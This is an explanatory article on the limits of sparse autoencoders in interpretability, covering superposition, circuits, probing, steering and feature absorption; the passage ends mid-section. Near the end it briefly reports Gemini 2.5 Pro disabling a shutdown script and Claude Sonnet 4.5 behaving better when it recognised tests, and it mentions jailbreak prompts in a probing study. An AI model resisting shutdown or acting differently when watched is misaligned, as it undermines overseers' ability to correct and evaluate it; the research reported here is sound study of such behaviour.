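# The limits of sparse autoencoders for finding circuits and functional organisation in large language models

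## What are sparse autoencoders, features and circuits?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a weighted sum of a few directions, drawn from a long list that it learned in training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use it mostly on large language models. Many of the learned directions match concepts that a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called this kind of decomposition a foothold for tracing circuits and building "a larger-scale understanding of models". Researchers still disagree about how well it supports that work.

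### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, that is, a column of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers). Each layer holds an attention block and a second block called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Neither block overwrites the vector at a position. Each takes the current vector as its input and adds its own result back, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

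h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token. Any vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position is an activation.

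An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream. Separate matrices determine which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them.

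The MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry of the middle vector separately. These entries are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, the computation depends on the choice of neuron axes. The residual stream has no such special axes, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful, though a single neuron might be.

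### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they make it hard to reason about the model one neuron at a time.

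The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model supposedly represents. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because when one feature is active, a readout along another feature's direction picks up a faint false signal. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, they seldom interfere with each other and the harm is small.

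*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features and one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the dimension stores the first minus the second. A readout that takes the positive part for the first feature and the negative part for the second is wrong only when both are on. If each is on independently for one input in a hundred, that happens for one input in ten thousand. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always guessing "off" for the second would fail on one input in a hundred. The readout must be nonlinear, because a linear one never accounts for more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

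Small networks find such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For instance, if two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

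### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions that cut across neurons, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps. The encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into a much longer vector f:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from it:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are matrices, b_e and b_d are constant offsets, and φ is a rule that sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f, together with its weights, is a latent. Column i of W_d is the direction d_i that belongs to latent i, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The decoder's output is therefore just b_d plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Training adjusts all of these numbers, over a very large sample of activations, to make the following loss small:

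loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term measures reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the output fails to reproduce. The second, S(f), penalises using many latents, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts relative to the error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that without the penalty the autoencoder could copy its input without separating anything, while too strong a penalty discards information. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at one token position. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google released autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. Their dictionaries have 16,000 to about a million latents and their target L0 values are between 10 and 150, so the target is for less than 1% of latents to be active at each position on average.

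Three versions of φ account for most of the autoencoders in the literature.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the early standard, sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the latents' values, which keeps latents quiet but also shrinks the ones that ought to be large.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so that it fixes L0 directly and needs no penalty.
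- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024) by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, leaves a value untouched if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and zeroes it otherwise, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

An example with two dimensions and three latents shows the difference. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same three directions, and the biases b_d and b_e are zero. The activation is x = (3, 4), which is 5 times d₃. Before φ is applied, each latent's value is the dot product of x with its direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. All three are positive because d₃ overlaps with both d₁ and d₂.

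| Rule | f | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, b_e = 0 | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 |
| ReLU, b_e = −4 for each latent | (0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 4.5 | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets the two false positives through. Lowering the offset removes them but also subtracts 4 from the true value. TopK and JumpReLU separate whether a latent is active from how strongly it is active. The L1 penalty also biases the value downward. With only the third latent active at value v, the loss is (5 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 5 − λ/2, so v is always below 5. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't shrink v, because it is the same whether v is 4 or 5.

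In this example, 3d₁ + 4d₂ also gives exactly (3, 4). Training favours d₃ because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. It would favour d₃ even if the language model had computed the two parts separately and later used them separately, because the standard loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activation. The latents' effects on the model's output therefore need to be checked separately. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving these effects out of the loss, since this made the check independent.

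It is therefore useful to distinguish a feature, which belongs to the language model if it exists at all, from a latent, which belongs to the autoencoder. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as the concept the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode it. McDougall and colleagues make the same distinction, though much of the earlier literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both. Even in the first sense, "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third but admitted that it was slightly circular.

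### Circuits, ablation and attribution

A dictionary describes what an activation contains at one place in the model. To explain how the model gets from its input to its output, we also need to know how its parts connect. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and their connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The parts may be attention heads and MLP blocks, or they may be latents. Circuits made of latents often rely on transcoders, which are sparse replacements for an MLP layer that predict the layer's output from its input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) uses a testable working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Its main task is copying. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D, and the circuit is a small set of connections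 that is enough to do this.

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by removing it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. The simplest method sets the part's activity to zero, and another sets it to its average over a dataset. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that both can push the model into states far from any that real text produces. Activation patching avoids this by using the part's activity from a different input. Researchers first run the model on the original prompt, then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information. They then repeat one of these runs with a single part's activity replaced by its value from the other. Putting the altered value into the original run tests whether the part is necessary, and putting the original value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. The choice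 among these three methods can change which circuit researchers find.

Ablating a latent means subtracting its contribution, f_i d_i, from the activation. Doing so for every latent on every prompt is slow, as each test needs its own run of the model: 10,000 parts and 1,000 prompts make ten million runs. First-order attribution estimates all the effects at once. Let m be some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the activation, which states how fast m changes as each coordinate changes. Then

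change in m from ablating latent i ≈ −f_i (d_i · g)

In the example above, suppose that g = (0.1, 0.2). For the third latent, d₃ · g is 0.22 and the latent's value is 5, so removing it lowers m by an estimated 5 × 0.22 = 1.1. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that for patching between two prompts, the same approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts there are.

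The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which it may not be. For example, a neuron just below its firing threshold has a gradient of zero, even though a large enough change to its input would activate it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with measured effects and found that they were weakly correlated (R² = 0.27) and that the estimates were about twice as large. This is a good reason to use attribution scores to shortlist parts and then test those parts with real ablation. A later refinement, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses, integrates gradients to get closer to the measured effect.

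### Three levels of explanation

One question is what a single latent responds to, and the usual evidence is the texts on which it is most active. Another is which parts of the model produce a given behaviour, and the evidence for that comes from ablation. A third is about the network's functional organisation, meaning how all its parts divide the work and interact across all inputs.

A good answer to the first question does not guarantee an answer to either of the others. Shi and colleagues observe that the network may not use a feature even if the feature is described well in words. In the arithmetic above, if g were (0.8, −0.6), then d₃ · g would be zero, and the third latent could have a flawless label and, to first order, no effect on the output. Replacing x with x̂ and finding that the model behaves as before does not settle the matter either, because a substitute can preserve behaviour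 without reproducing the original computation. Mechanistic faithfulness means agreement with how the model computes its output, not only with what the output is. It requires the explanation to predict the results of interventions that were not used to build it.

Generalising from circuits to the whole network is no safer. Most circuit discovery methods, as Barez and colleagues note, explain why the model produced one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. Circuits are also not unique. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search on the same model and task, they found different sets of connections that did the same computation. Even a hundred circuits, each for a different task, would not show what the same attention heads do on the rest of the text the model handles, or whether they form larger units there.

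## What do sparse autoencoders capture well, and where do they fall short in use?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because people could interpret the latents they found. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. One of the researchers then scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, giving points for a confident and consistent hypothesis about what each unit responds to. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

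A year later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For a few latents they had another Claude model rate, from 0 to 3, how well each text matched the latent's description, and the texts with the highest values nearly always matched. They also steered the model by clamping latents, which means holding a latent at a chosen value α while the model runs. The procedure, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also use, adds the reconstruction error back after the edit, so the rest of the model receives

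x′ = x̂ + (α − f_i) d_i + (x − x̂) = x + (α − f_i) d_i.

Clamping the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its usual maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for coding errors made Claude predict an error message for code without a bug. Clamping only adds a multiple of one direction to the activation, which can be done with a direction found by any method. Training an autoencoder is therefore worth the compute only if its directions are better than those from methods that need less.

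In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. They relied on automatic measures to evaluate their dictionaries, such as whether a simple pattern of words predicts when a latent fires, and scores generally improved as dictionaries grew. They acknowledged that many of the latents fired with no clear pattern, and that the reconstructed activations lost much of what GPT-4 uses to predict text.

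### Detecting a known concept

The standard low-compute method is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and is trained on labelled examples. Such a probe can rely on accidental cues in its training data. If latents match the concepts that matter, a probe limited to a few latents should have fewer such cues available and do better on new kinds of data.

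Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction in 2025 on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. Some of their 4,046 training prompts wrapped the request in a jailbreak, which is text written to get around a model's refusals. Others turned a harmful text into a harmless request, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the probes' training data.

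The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on new kinds of prompts. No single autoencoder latent could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the data and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probe.

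Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not help with that. Smith and colleagues largely agreed, saying that in hindsight they were unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should win. But the objection does not apply to one of their results. An ordinary linear probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, with no limit on the number of latents involved, also did worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

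A single task might suit autoencoders badly, so a test across many tasks is stronger evidence. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. To test whether these latent-based probes add anything to five ordinary methods, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored it on test data, once with the probes among the candidates and once without.

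With ample, balanced data, a latent-based probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples and skewed the classes up to 19 to 1, but still found no meaningful gain. When labels were corrupted or the test data were shifted, logistic regression again matched or beat the latent-based probes. In one case, a latent that apparently stood for "living room" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but did not fire on the French translation. Its label fit the texts people had looked at but was too broad for what the latent responded to.

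An earlier success also turned out to rest on a weak comparison. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for probes that use each SAE latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed this, the share of datasets on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to draw on the whole prompt too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this happened repeatedly, with promising results disappearing whenever the researchers worked hard on the baseline.

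### Steering towards a known concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from automatically written labels for the autoencoders' latents, which should have favoured the autoencoders. For each concept they generated 144 training texts. The simplest alternative was difference-in-means, which averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

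The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
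| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Counting words detected a concept far better than the latent labelled with it. But when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose the latent, the detection score rose to 0.917. Much of the poor detection was therefore due to the labels, since a suitable latent often existed under a different one. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, so a latent that reliably detects a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it.

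Jørgensen and Hansen offered a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They matched latents to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, kept the 50 best pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, although prompting remained better. Dropping the step that screened latents for their effect on the output made little difference, because latents chosen for matching a tag already tended to produce that topic. This is good evidence that a careful label can describe both what a latent responds to and what it does.

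The comparison with *AxBench* is imperfect, though, because keeping the 50 best pairs shows only that some latents steer well, not that a dictionary has a good latent for any concept someone wants. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in products.

### Are the latents necessary, and are they distinct?

For finding circuits, whether the model depends on what latents represent matters more than whether the latents make good tools. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on latents that stand for a single word and its variants, the easiest case to check because the right label is hardly in dispute. They ablated such latents in every layer of seven pairings of a model with a family of autoencoders. In 178 of the 208 layers,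 this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating other latents of similar strength did.

Removing a latent usually has a small effect. About half of the latents correspond to ordinary nouns, and removing one of these lowered its word's score by 0.063 on average. Only 13% of them changed the score by more than 0.1. For latents that correspond to numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522. Removing a latent in a late layer changed the output directly, while removing one in an early layer mostly disturbed the layers after it.

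The choice of autoencoder also affected the results. When Cho and colleagues removed a LlamaScope latent, the word stayed close to its previous rank among the candidates 96–98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the activation could compensate. In most of the tests on Gemma models, this happened 62–71% of the time. LlamaScope was built for other language models, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. But Cho and colleagues also found differences between two families of autoencoders trained on the same Gemma models. Whether a latent appears necessary therefore depends partly on who trained the dictionary and how, and so does any circuit built from latents.

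In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked at a different weakness. Interpretability scores usually average over all latents equally, even though a few do much of the work: the ten that fire most often typically supply 7.8% of the total latent value at a position. Zhang and Wang measured a latent's dominance on an input x as

ρ_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

and averaged it over inputs. To score a latent's description, they gave it to a language model along with three texts and asked the model to rank them by how strongly the latent fires. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. Over more than 600 autoencoders, the model succeeded for 61.8% of questions about the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others.

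That difference is small, and it is absent in two of the seven architectures. Zhang and Wang's results on redundancy look more serious. Dominant latents were more likely than others to share nearly the same decoder direction with another latent. In one autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, for example, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They almost never fire together, yet their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the model where neither latent was active, the score of the same target word rose by similar amounts (0.556 and 0.611). They call this feature sharding. Explanations of single prompts would credit whichever latent fired, making one effect look like two separate mechanisms.

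Standard quality measures can miss such problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four architectures on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The recovery rate for real language models could be quite different, but a good reconstruction does not guarantee that the dictionary has found the right directions.

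### Discovering concepts versus acting on them

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) proposes a way to reconcile the early successes with the poor results in use. In probing and steering, a researcher names the concept in advance and can collect examples of it. Supervised methods learn directly from those examples, so they unsurprisingly perform better. In discovery, the researcher doesn't yet know the concept and so can't label examples of it, but can still use a dictionary by sorting its latents by how well they separate two groups of texts, such as notes on patients with good and bad outcomes, and reading the top of the list.

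Smith and colleagues benefited from this in their own negative study. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar cues before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the ordinary probe's success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, credits autoencoders with helping to make two more ambitious discoveries: that models represent whether they know facts about an entity, and that they sometimes plan ahead implicitly. It also mentions an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others had to find it.

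It is less clear that autoencoders beat other tools for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed from a single latent that CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, contains many wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that plain logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, although the latent was considerably more accurate on them. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space. Running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text gave the same clue. Marks reports that even in the hidden-goal exercise, searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

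Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to discovery than to acting on known concepts, but this is partly because they are so weak at the latter. Few studies have compared them with other discovery methods. An unexpected latent gives researchers something to test, but the lack of a latent for a concept is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Marks thinks sparse autoencoders are most valuable when researchers know the concept but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts professions from biographies, trained on data in which profession and gender always coincide. Someone who can interpret the autoencoder's latents can remove the ones about gender without any examples that separate the two. The argument seems sound in principle, but the demonstration is somewhat less convincing because deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

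### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's team cut back its research on autoencoders partly because of the probing study and partly for other reasons, including failed attempts elsewhere to make models forget dangerous knowledge. In December 2025 it also gave up the complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main aim. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity but learned little, because nobody could tell what a lower but still sizeable error would allow people to do. The team now wants to validate each project on a proxy task, a measurable task that tracks progress towards a larger goal, in this case the safety of advanced AI.

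In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in those tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising when someone was testing it. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than the simple direction, despite all the work that had gone into them.

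The team also recommends trying the easiest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the most important scientific advances rarely come from people who can say beforehand what their work will be good for. The team had already granted in the post that this kind of objection might be right and that part of the field should work that way, but argued that researchers already lean towards problems they find intellectually satisfying. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which announced its own change of priorities a year later, puts less weight on proxy tasks and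 uses them mainly as a final check. The Google DeepMind team still recommends learned dictionaries for exploration, and it advises people who already have trained transcoders to treat attribution graphs, which map the estimated effects of latents on one another for a single prompt, as a standard tool.

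## Why does one concept end up spread over many latents?

The near-duplicate latents that Zhang and Wang found are one case of a wider problem. The loss that trains a sparse autoencoder falls when fewer latents are active, but it has no term for giving each concept its own latent. Splitting a concept across several latents, or merging two concepts into one latent, often lowers the loss. Researchers distinguish four versions of this problem: splitting, absorption, composition and hedging.

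In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, they instead found three latents, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Each is easy to interpret, but the larger dictionary has no latent for base64 in general.

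In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some examples of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the direction for starting with S. The texts on which the general latent is most active don't reveal the gap, because those words all start with S.

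Composition merges unrelated features into a single latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for every combination, so that a blue square activates only one, but "blue" is then spread over three latents. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, this would take 10,000 combined latents instead of 200 separate ones, so larger dictionaries have more room for composition.

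Hedging occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. According to Shi and colleagues, merging correlated features into one latent can then lower the reconstruction error. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, unlike the other three problems, which are driven by the sparsity penalty.

### Why a latent with gaps lowers the loss

Suppose that a model represents two features along perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, both of length 1. Feature 1 is "starts with S" and feature 2 is "short", so feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. Feature 1 occurs alone with probability 0.2, both occur with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.7. The activation is therefore w₁, w₁ + w₂ or zero. Two dictionaries with two latents each can reconstruct it:

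| | Separate latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | w₁ and w₂ | w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 |
| Encoder directions | w₁ and w₂ | w₁ − w₂ and √2 w₂ |
| Latent values when x = w₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Latent values when x = w₁ + w₂ | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Expected L1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.34 |
| Expected L0 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 |

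Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so only sparsity separates them. In the absorbing dictionary, the first latent now means "starts with S, except for *short*". This dictionary has the lower loss whether the penalty adds up the latents' values or counts the active latents. TopK has no penalty, but *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect is the same, because using one latent instead of two frees a place for another latent.

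Training can get there gradually. Let δ be the share of w₁ that has moved into the second latent. When both features are present, the first latent has the value 1 − δ and the second √(1 + δ²), so the expected L1 is

0.2 + 0.1 [(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)].

The L1 falls steadily from 0.40 at δ = 0 to 0.36 at δ = 0.5 and 0.34 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove the same point without constraining the decoder directions to length 1, and there the L1 falls to 0.3. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof covers only one family of dictionaries and does not show that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

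A later result removes much of that doubt. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent fires only while another is active. A small rearrangement makes this plausible. If latent 2 fires only while latent 1 does, then for any small ε

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ = (f₁ − εf₂)d₁ + f₂(d₂ + εd₁).

The reconstruction is the same on both sides. Latent 1's value stays positive because it is always on when latent 2 is. Once the new direction is scaled back to length 1, the L1 penalty is lower by about εf₂(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions. Absorbing a little more therefore always lowers the penalty, whatever the angle and however strongly the features fire. Dorrell assumes an encoder that finds the best values for every input, which real encoders only approximate.

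The same reasoning explains splitting. If specific latents cover every case of a general feature, absorption leaves the general latent with nothing to fire on, and it drops out of the dictionary. Dorrell therefore warns against concluding from the three base64 latents that the model has no general concept of base64.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, absorption affected only that pair. Absorption was sometimes partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes didn't fire at all and sometimes fired weakly, at 0.22 instead of 1, which is harder to notice. Milder absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

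The two-feature example also shows hedging if the dictionary has only one latent. If that latent points along w₁, the expected squared error is 0.1, because the latent misses w₂ whenever both features occur. Tilting it 22.5 degrees towards w₂ reduces the error to 0.06, but the latent then no longer represents either feature.

The terms are not entirely settled. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, describe hedging as a mismatch between the direction that the encoder reads and the one that the decoder writes. They also use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a general latent displaces the specific ones, so that a dictionary has a latent for fruit but none for apple, banana or pear. In their model, each of k fruits present adds a shared fruit direction plus its own part of length α. Separate latents for the k fruits cost λk in sparsity and leave no error. A single fruit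 latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it has the lower loss when

λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With three fruits and α = 0.5, that means any λ above 0.375. In this outcome the specific latents are missing, whereas Chanin and colleagues describe a general latent that fails to fire. The absorption rates in other papers measure how often this failure occurs.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

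Chanin and colleagues used spelling to measure how common absorption is in real models, because the correct answer is always known. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the activations at that new word, then looked for the latent closest to each probe. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, Google's earlier release for the Gemma 2 models, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

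No autoencoder matched the probes. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones. Some failures were cases of splitting. For instance, one dictionary had a latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together they detect the letter.

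Absorption is harder to spot. The S latent came from layer 3 and had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every word starting with S and nothing else. On "short", the latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent usually does. It therefore added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

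Ablation showed that the model depended on the S direction in the "short" latent. Removing the latent lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average incorrect letter's, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5, according to Shi and colleagues. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before ablating the rest. Together, these results are strong evidence of absorption, at least for this latent.

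To estimate how often absorption happens, they took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's latents activated. They counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Llama and Qwen models.

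These rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting the data, and Shi and colleagues point out that there is no estimate of false positives. The method also misses general latents that fire too weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, so the true rate could well be higher. It stops working after layer 17, because attention has moved the letter to the last position in the prompt. First letters also form an unusually clean hierarchy, since "short" starts with S in every context. The experiments therefore show that absorption is widespread, but they don't measure how common it is for looser concepts such as deception.

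### Why no dictionary size is the right one

If small dictionaries mix correlated features within a latent and large ones split one concept across several latents, an intermediate size might be right. Leask and colleagues tested whether any size gives canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

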